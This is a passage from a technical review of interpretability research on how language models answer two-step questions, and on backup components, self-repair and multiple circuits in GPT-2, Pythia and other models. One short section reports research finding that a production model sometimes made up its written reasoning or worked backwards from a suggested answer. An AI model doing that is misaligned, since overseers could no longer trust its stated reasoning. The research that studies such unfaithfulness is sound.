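| "Dallas" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "state of" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital of" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 1 | −2 | 5 | 4 |

The two relations determine what kind of answer wins, and the 1 in the "Dallas" row puts Austin ahead of Sacramento. The network never looks up the capital of Texas, and no training example paired Dallas with Austin. The 1 arises because training favours the simplest set of scores that fits all the examples, meaning a low-rank matrix. The identity examples and the second-step facts make "Texas" promote both Texas and Austin. Since "Dallas" must also promote Texas, it acquires the same pattern. Without the identity examples, the 1 would be 0 and the two capitals would tie.

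Lin and colleagues' theory covers the simplified network with one type of first step. Their evidence that GPT-2 learns the same shortcut is less direct. GPT-2 produces similar patterns of scores, and its accuracy falls along with the simplified network's as the task becomes more complex. They also found that correct two-step answers in fine-tuned language models consistently coincided with a direct association between subject and answer, but this doesn't prove that the answers relied on that association.

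Their result exposes a gap in the co-occurrence filter. If a network can learn to associate two terms that never appeared together, then removing questions whose terms did appear together doesn't rule out a direct route. Even the OLMo result doesn't rule one out, because a network would have to learn both facts first whether it used a direct route or inference.

### When the bridge is present but the answer doesn't depend on it

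A model can contain a readable bridge without using it to reach the answer, although researchers sometimes treat such a bridge as a sign of two-step reasoning. In the invented table, "Texas" has the highest score in the "Dallas" row, so a researcher who read that row would find the bridge. But changing the Texas score from 3 to 0 would leave Austin's score at 5. The bridge is there because the network also has to answer questions about which state Dallas is in.

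The questions answered wrongly in Zhang and colleagues' study are a second counterexample. The lower layers formed the bridge correctly, but the upper layers couldn't use it, so a readable bridge doesn't even guarantee a correct answer.

A strong bridge can also compete with the answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested Llama2-7B on 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model preferred the right answer (here, Leopold) on 52.3% of them and the bridge (Mozart's mother, Maria) on 42.4%. The position of the first relation ("mother") had more influence when the model wrongly chose the bridge than when it answered correctly. According to the paper, the final position extracts this information at around layer 28, when few layers remain to look up the spouse, so it raises the score of "Maria" more than the score of "Leopold".

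The order in which the terms appear is somewhat better evidence, but it can also mislead. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable no later than the bridge, and that this is more common in questions with more steps. An answer that appears first can't have come from a bridge that forms later, but later layers could use the bridge to strengthen an answer that a direct route had already promoted. The bridge may also have been present in a form that the method missed. The logit lens detects only information that already points towards output words, and Yang and colleagues treat their Patchscopes results as a lower bound. So the 77% figure for world cities in *MicroLens* suggests memorised links but doesn't establish them.

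Replacing the bridge is a more direct test. If the answer changes to match the replacement, as it did in Haiku, the model can use the bridge. Removing the bridge is less informative because a direct route could keep the answer unchanged unless researchers weaken that route too.

The direct route also matters when developers edit a model's knowledge. If a developer changed the stored capital of Texas to Houston, the two-step route would lead from Dallas to Houston, but a direct association would still lead to Austin. According to Pan and colleagues' survey, Ju and colleagues (2024) traced failures of this kind to "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last terms.

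### Parallel pathways in written reasoning

Models usually do much better on two-step questions when they write out the steps (chain of thought). In Yang and colleagues' tests, this raised GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing anything down didn't help. When it did write out the steps, 96% of its failures involved a wrong bridge (the answer to the first step). Models therefore probably use the written bridge to answer year questions, which they rarely get right without it. On country questions, the best models usually succeed either way, so the written steps may accompany an internal computation that would have been enough.

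Dutta and colleagues (2024) found parallel routes of this kind in a Llama-2 model answering multi-step questions about how categories relate. As Pan and colleagues describe the result, one route led directly from the question toward an answer while another followed the written procedure, and the two converged in later layers. Dutta and colleagues call this a "functional rift". Pan and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic heuristics as evidence of parallel pathways during written reasoning, but those experiments used sums with no written steps.

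Newer work suggests that the written steps don't always determine the answer. Pan and colleagues report that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models reaching correct answers after early mistakes, sometimes without correcting them in the text. The models could have used a parallel route, or they could have corrected the mistakes internally at a later step. Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku, a production model, and distinguished cases where it performed the steps it wrote from cases where it made them up or worked backwards from an answer a person had suggested.

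Replacing the written steps with meaningless text does not reliably test whether the model needs them, because each extra token still allows more computation, which the model may use to perform the missing steps internally. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that models could solve some complex problems after generating only filler such as dots.

A more informative test is to change the bridge in the text. In the Johansson example, a researcher could replace 1984 with 1988, when South Korea hosted the Summer Olympics. If the model then answers "South Korea", the written year controls the answer. If it still answers "United States", another route is stronger, whether a direct association or the model's own recall of the year. The logit difference between the two countries would also show any partial effect of the written year.

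## Backup components and self-repair after damage

In preemption, one component performs a task that another could have performed. Researchers found the best-known cases in language models because some ablations caused less damage than they expected. The surviving behaviour has at least two possible explanations. A spare component may have become active, or a component that was suppressing the answer may have stopped doing so. Only the first gives the model a second way to do the task. The experiments described here used research or open models, not production models.

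### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification contains 26 attention heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. At the final word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for the sentence's subject) use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". The signal depends more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

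Like the name movers, two more heads attend to Mary, but they lower the score of her name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three they had found at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing Mary's name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of these eight had behaved much like name movers, while two had copied both names equally and two had favoured John.

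Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the backup heads. The full circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, and a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads did about as well. Even the full circuit was incomplete. A search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

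### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind research model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers recompute their outputs.

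For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes of self-repair. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The other cause was in the late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer. When the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated, these "erasing" layers lowered the score less.

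Later attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations than after late ones. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. At that layer, the direct effect of the ablated component explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. The model recovered about 70% of the lost effect where the effects were strongest.

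The original results on the Hydra effect already included evidence for both explanations. An attention layer that contributes more after another layer is removed might be a backup, but an MLP layer that erases less is not performing the removed layer's function.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time. They defined it as

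self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head changes its direct effect by −0.5, but the logit changes by only −0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the model recovers 60% of what the head contributed.

Researchers found self-repair in several families of open models, mainly for attention heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another. In the second case, ablating the head improved the prediction.

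Some of this repair doesn't involve any later head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

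For the same head, if the original logit was 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore changes by −0.21. The 2% change in scale produces nearly all the self-repair in the example, even though no other component's output changes.

Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, where no head or MLP layer reads the output of the last layer's heads. Ablating one of those heads still did less damage than its direct effect implied. Across models, they estimated that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, with the figure for each token clipped to between 0 and 100%. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and advise treating it as rough.

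Another part of the repair comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads its output and subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If researchers ablate the early component, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the measured self-repair is 0.7x.

A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron restored 10% of one head's direct effect, but which neuron did this varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

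### Why ablating the main component can't distinguish a backup from an eraser

The invented numbers below compare a partial backup with an eraser. The main component contributes 4 in both cases. The backup contributes nothing until the main component is removed, and then contributes 2.8. The eraser subtracts 2.8 until the main component is removed, and then stops. In the eraser's case, the rest of the model contributes 2.8, so both intact models total 4.

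| Second component | Intact logit difference | Without main component | Without second component | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Eraser | 4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

Ablating the main component gives the same result in both rows. The earlier test for redundancy, which subtracts the two separate drops from the joint drop, also doesn't distinguish the backup from the eraser. It gives 4 − (1.2 + 0) = 2.8 for the backup and 1.2 − (1.2 − 2.8) = 2.8 for the eraser. Any method that ablates the main component and looks for others whose removal then matters more would therefore find both backups and erasers.

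Ablating the second component alone does distinguish them. Removing a dormant backup changes nothing, while removing an eraser makes the right answer more likely.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They say the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the main component before anyone ablated it.

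Researchers gave four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as whether the Colosseum is in Italy or Spain. The researchers measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

In each model, one or two neurons had an unusually large effect. Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the opposite statement removed 53–57% of the model's total margin.

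Instead of only switching the core off, they varied its signal gradually. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ. A dose of +1 is the core's normal activity on the statement, −1 is its activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then for the true statement

activity = 4 + 2λ

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but researchers don't choose the doses. Setting this neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict more strongly than the false statement would. Replacing its activity with an average of 4 gives λ = 0, as intended. But for another pair, with activities of 7 and 6, the same average gives λ = −5. Some of the mean ablations that Ahmad and colleagues calculated were this extreme, which could explain part of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

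They then measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict at each dose. They gave that component its activity from the opposite statement, with the core's signal reversed to match, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution, E, supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose the law

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to that signal. If γ is positive, the component is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. If γ is negative, it is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls.

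One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B shows why this matters. On true statements, its fitted line is roughly E = −1.78 − 1.16λ.

| Dose | Core's signal | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −2.94 |
| 0 | Neutral | −1.78 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.62 |

As the core's signal disappears and then reverses, the neuron's contribution rises by 2.3 logits. The neuron still pushes against the right verdict at all three doses, only less strongly, so it doesn't replace the core within this range. Someone running an ablation study could easily count the rise as compensation. The neuron does push toward the right verdict at more extreme doses, such as −3, but these take the core's signal well past what the opposite statement would produce.

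### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions (individual neurons or similar small units), and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The team chose these directions because they made words such as "true" and "false" more or less likely, so we can't infer from this ratio how common counterweights are in general.

They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but not strong evidence that it follows a straight line, because joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the values at +0.5 and −0.5 better.

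A gradual change in the average also doesn't rule out sudden switches on individual prompts. Suppose a backup switches on at a dose of 0.8 on one prompt, 0.3 on another and −0.4 on a third. If the thresholds were spread evenly across hundreds of prompts, the backup's average contribution would rise in a nearly straight line. Plotting each prompt's response separately would show whether this happens.

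Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the IOI circuit, which other researchers had chosen and described. They treated two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were among Wang and colleagues' backup heads. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

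This fits the idea of released opposition well for the negative name mover. McDougall and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that this head suppresses whatever name the earlier heads promote, a behaviour they called copy suppression. It fits less well for head 0 in layer 10, another of the seven and the third of Wang and colleagues' name movers. That head supports Mary in the intact model, and its negative slope means it supports her more when the other two name movers support her less. This looks more like gradually taking over their role than releasing opposition.

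The term "counterweight" therefore covers two different behaviours, because the slope shows how a component's contribution changes but not whether it began below zero. To separate them, researchers need to look at the contribution in the intact model:

- A negative contribution that shrinks after ablation is released opposition.
- A positive contribution that grows after ablation is work that the components already shared.
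- A contribution near zero that appears only after ablation is a dormant backup.

Ahmad and colleagues' results include many clear cases of released opposition. But their Llama model also had a few directions that had no reliable effect when the model was intact but supported the verdict once the core's signal reversed, although only by about a hundredth of a logit. They say they haven't ruled out components that become active only under ablation.

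They also found that the alignment between a direction's weights and the core's output partly predicted how steep that direction's slope was. The connection therefore exists before any ablation, but a dormant backup would have one too, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

The law has other limits. The line stops fitting beyond a dose of −1, where the responses eventually level off, and many ordinary ablations fall outside the range where the law holds. Mean-ablating one of the two core name movers fell outside that range on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the other. The main experiments cover only one task and one position in the text. The IOI result also depends partly on the choice of reference value, since all ten heads passed under the alternative the researchers tried. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This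 doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because the experiment swapped the core's activity instead of deleting it, and swapping doesn't shorten the stream in the same way.

### Released suppression and other responses in the same model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released suppression separately from other responses. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences and divided the repair into the change in copy-suppression heads, the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the change due to normalisation.

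When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by suppressing the name less, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14. In the intact model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41, so they could restore at most that much by ceasing to suppress the name. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads.

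Released copy suppression therefore can't explain all the repair in this model. The 0.51 combines every other change, including changes in the surviving retrieval heads' contributions and any weakening of erasure by MLP neurons after the ablation. It isn't necessarily due to dormant backups.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. Self-repair was much weaker in the largest one.

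| Measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.5 logits | 0.5 logits |
| Resulting change in the logit difference | About +0.05 | About −0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | About 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Loss remaining after copy suppression weakened | About 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other attention heads | About 80% | About 9% |

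The last row comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed about 0.8 logits. The ablation slightly improved the answer in the smallest model, while about three quarters of the damage reached the output in the largest. Single ablations may therefore be less misleading in larger models, at least on this task. The OPT models showed a similar trend. But size can't be the only factor, because self-repair was strong in Chinchilla 7B, which researchers tested by ablating whole layers on factual prompts.

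The repair also occurred without ablation. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at much lower precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. So self-repair can hide damage caused by compression, which developers use to run models more cheaply.

### Why training might produce self-repair

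Wang and colleagues proposed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activity to zero. A network trained this way has to work when parts of it are missing, so backups would be useful. Without dropout, they would seem to waste capacity, since nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use.

But Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and it still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, although dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training sometimes breaks components by accident, creating a "natural dropout".

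Rushing and Nanda's "iterative inference" hypothesis explains self-repair without assuming that a model has mechanisms specifically for handling damage. Under this hypothesis, many layers refine a provisional answer held in the residual stream. If an early head has already copied Mary's name to the output, later heads add nothing. If a researcher ablates the early head, the name is still missing when a later head runs, so the later head copies it instead.

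Some evidence supports this hypothesis. The backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text, so they do more than replace damaged heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names there too. But the heads that detect repeated sequences don't seem to self-repair, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every kind of component.

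The erasing components may likewise exist to correct an earlier prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, and later layers reduced this excess. Copy suppression broadly rose and fell with the excess during training. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct the excess, but the evidence is only a correlation. The two largest models showed no excess on average, which might explain why they had less suppression to release.

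A related kind of correction happens in ordinary runs of many open models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, which means that the later output cancels about a fifth of the earlier one when the two have equal length. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

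This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that much of the response exists before any ablation. The pattern seems to be learned, since it was absent early in OLMo 7B's training and appeared about a fifth of the way through. However, Patrawala and colleagues found it in only five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so the pattern can't explain the original backup heads, which were found in that model. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that dropout prevented the pattern in GPT-2. If so, dropout discourages one kind of compensation even if it encourages another.

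Training can also favour redundancy directly. Developers often use weight decay, which penalises large weights by adding up their squares. This penalty can be lower when several components share the work of producing an answer. Suppose their contributions must total 4. The penalty is 4² = 16 if one component supplies everything, 2² + 2² = 8 if two supply 2 each, and 4 if four supply 1 each.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies transformers that grok, meaning that they first memorise their training examples and later learn the general rule. It reports that once a network has almost no errors left to correct, weight decay dominates training and spreads weight across all the functionally equivalent solutions. The paper predicts that more redundancy and stronger weight decay each make grokking happen sooner, and its experiments confirmed both predictions.

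Weight decay explains additive contributions better than it explains dormant backups. Components that divide the work are all active in the intact model. If a component never contributed to any answer, its weights would not reduce the loss, and weight decay would gradually shrink them. A backup should therefore last only if it is useful on some other text, as the backup name movers seem to be. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant when researchers study only one narrow task.

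## Many circuits or one mechanism described many ways

Two circuits can reproduce the same behaviour while sharing almost no connections. The model might then have two mechanisms, or it might have one that two searches described differently. Measuring faithfulness can't settle which, because both circuits reproduce the behaviour.

### Every valid explanation of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues either found a circuit and then interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. They found several error-free circuits in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and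 several algorithms that matched the same network's internal activity. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

Suppose a network must output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Three of its units each detect this, and the output is 1 if any of them is active. Any combination of one or more of these units gives the correct output, so there are seven valid circuits. With ten such units there would be 1,023. Each unit also has several valid interpretations, because taking the logical AND of two inputs, multiplying them and picking the smaller one all give the same result when the inputs are 0 or 1.

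The three units are copies that run at the same time, while the three interpretations are different descriptions of what one unit does. A long list of valid explanations can therefore include both duplicate mechanisms in the network and duplicate descriptions of a single mechanism.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models also have many circuits per task. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and looked for sets of edges that could do a task with every other edge set to zero. They call such a set a "sheaf" to distinguish it from circuits that need realistic values in the rest of the model.

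Their search learns a probability p of keeping each edge, much as edge pruning does. To find a second circuit unlike the first, they add an overlap penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task error + a × size + b × incompleteness + c × overlap

overlap = (sum of p over the edges of the first circuit) / (number of edges in the model)

The weights a, b and c set the importance of each term. Keeping an edge from the first circuit now adds a penalty, so the search favours other edges if they work equally well.

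For the IOI task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name on 100% of prompts, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits found with the penalty overlapped by 5–11% and scored at least 91%.

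The circuits look more similar if we count components instead of edges. The two IOI circuits had 64% of their heads and MLP layers in common. Each used around 70% of the model's components, so we would expect an overlap of about 54% by chance. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect these components.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit, an overlap of 0.15%. This figure exaggerates the diversity, because with each new run the number of shared edges can only fall and the total can only rise. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, so the 11 edges are evidence of common structure. On their own, they gave over 90% accuracy.

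### The three-edge core

Chen and colleagues found that three of those 11 edges reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and then head 7 in layer 10 to the output. The researchers also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
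| All three | 31.2% |

They correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but the pattern is odd for a chain. Removing any one edge already breaks the path, so the further damage from removing a second must come from the other routes that use these edges. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on about two thirds of prompts, so it still distinguishes between the names.

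The core as a whole seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers banned all three of its edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. Two circuits can therefore have a low overlap percentage and still depend on the same few edges, because the percentage gives every edge equal weight.

Chen and colleagues respond that the core is unnecessary if we split the task in two. In some IOI sentences the repeated name comes first ("Brian and Justin... Brian said to"), and in others it comes second ("Jason and Dustin... Dustin gave it to"). When the search was run on each type separately, it found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

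However, each half is easier than the whole task. In the second type, the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, so a circuit could copy that name without detecting which name is repeated. Copying the first name would fail on every sentence of the first type. So the result doesn't show that the model has a way to do the whole task without the core.

### Whether the intact model performs these computations

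A search that can keep or cut any of 32,491 edges might assemble a computation that the intact model never performs. The resulting circuit would use the model's own weights, but it would not explain how the model normally behaves.

The three-edge path looks like an example. Head 7 in layer 10 is a negative name mover, so it normally lowers the score of "Mary". An attention head has separate inputs for deciding where to attend and what to copy. The three-edge circuit keeps only the input for what to copy, so the head can't pick out particular words. It would probably spread its attention evenly and lower each name's score once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that works against that answer in the intact model. This is an inference from the head's known behaviour,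 but it would explain how a path that cannot detect repetition could score 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are already active in the normal model, unlike backup heads that respond to damage. Their main experiments show only that each circuit is sufficient when the other edges are set to zero. Removing either of the two IOI circuits from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%.

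This result is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so a separate second mechanism should have preserved most of the behaviour. Both circuits may need the 96 edges they share, or each may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The test isn't decisive, because setting over a thousand edges to zero may also disrupt whatever remains. The incompleteness term also favours circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour.

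The search objective affects how many circuits there seem to be. Chen and colleagues repeated edge pruning on IOI with two objectives. When circuits had to preserve the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, any two overlapped by at least 34%. When they only had to favour the right name over the wrong one, the overlap fell as low as 6.4%. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce less of the model's behaviour.

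But learned masks can't explain all of it. ACDC trains no mask, yet it found different IOI circuits when only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer changed. 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small would be a useful control for the mask methods. If the same search found accurate circuits there too, high accuracy would be weak evidence about what the trained model had learned.

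### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should exist. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The model is a sum of contributions from its edges, with no normalisation, and cutting an edge removes only its own contribution.
- Each edge changes the answer scores by roughly the same amount whichever other edges are present.
- The full model's top answer leads by a clear margin on every prompt, and cutting edges changes each score by less than half that margin.

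The rest of the argument is counting. Suppose a circuit keeps s of E edges, no edge changes any score by more than B, and differences smaller than δ don't matter. If D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores per prompt, then

number of circuits = E! / (s! × (E − s)!)

number of distinguishable results ≤ (2sB/δ + 1)^D

The proof rounds 2sB/δ up to a whole number. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must give nearly the same scores. If there are enough circuits, at least two with nearly the same scores will also share few edges.

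The second assumption is the hardest to accept, because saturation and self-repair both make an edge's effect depend on what else is active, and these circuits remove more than 95% of the edges. The counting argument also stops working once there are enough prompts. The proof treats each head's or MLP layer's output as one edge, so a model of GPT-2 small's shape has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2^156 circuits of any given size. Even with only two distinguishable results per prompt, 156 prompts would allow 2^156 combinations, more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee would disappear. Using the 32,491 finer edges would raise the limit to about 7,200 prompts for circuits the size of the smaller IOI one, or fewer if each prompt had more possible results.

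The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could still differ from the full model, so the theorem has to assume separately that each stays close to it. The counting argument makes non-uniqueness plausible but doesn't establish how many circuits GPT-2 small has for IOI.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with limited overlap, but they conclude that the circuits describe one mechanism. (The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu.) In their copying task, the model receives five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and it has to produce the sixth. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million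 to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 39% on average, and circuits from different bands overlapped by 37%. The gap was between one and three percentage points in every model, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples rather than from differences in how the models handle rare and common words.

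The researchers then tested whether the differences had any function. They took the edges found in all five word-frequency bands and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas edges that did something special for rare words, for example, should have helped little with common ones. Without the shared edges, the band-specific edges achieved 0% accuracy.

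The strict core, meaning the edges that appeared in all five conditions, performed much worse alone than the full circuits did, keeping only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap in all four models above 70 million parameters. This suggests that many of the edges can substitute for one another, and that ACDC keeps different ones each time.

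Two further results from the largest model are less clear. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits contain more edges. That is plausible, but the smaller circuits must still lack something the model uses for rarer words.

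They also copied the model's state at the final position from one prompt to another. In models above 70 million parameters, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would also produce this result if they wrote their answers in the same format.

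The transfer results are stronger, and they don't depend on ACDC alone. EAP-IG selected substantially different edges, but its circuits had an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points on their own band. The main pattern also held on the task of choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. But on that task, circuits from the rarer bands were not consistently larger, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

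### Checking that the test can find two mechanisms

To check that the test could find more than one mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect. The researchers ran these checks before searching for circuits.

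| Comparison in these six networks | Edge overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 79% | 99.9% of the original |
| Circuits for different rules | 21% | 58% |

The first accuracy is the ratio of a circuit's score on a new sample to its score on the original one. Based on size alone, the circuits for the two rules would be expected to overlap by about 14%. Edges specific to one rule also did not help on the other, whereas edges specific to one frequency band helped on every band. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss a subtler division in a large pretrained model, for example if the model used the same edge differently at different positions in the text.

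The way researchers switch off the rest of the model can also hide differences between circuits. An edge-level test keeps only the edges selected by the search. The more common source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the strict core in the copying task, measured accuracy was higher under the source-level test than under the edge-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Because the source-level test restores connections that were rejected in the search, two incomplete circuits can both look complete.

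Bayat Makou and colleagues list three possible reasons why circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several small sets of edges may describe the same computation equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They think their evidence supports the first two and is only consistent with the third. When they removed a circuit, accuracy was 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and below 0.5% for the other six, so no independent pathway took over in these experiments.

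### Different mechanisms inside one task

A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one for addition, one for entity binding, and one for an equal mixture of the two tasks. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model outputs the contents of one box.

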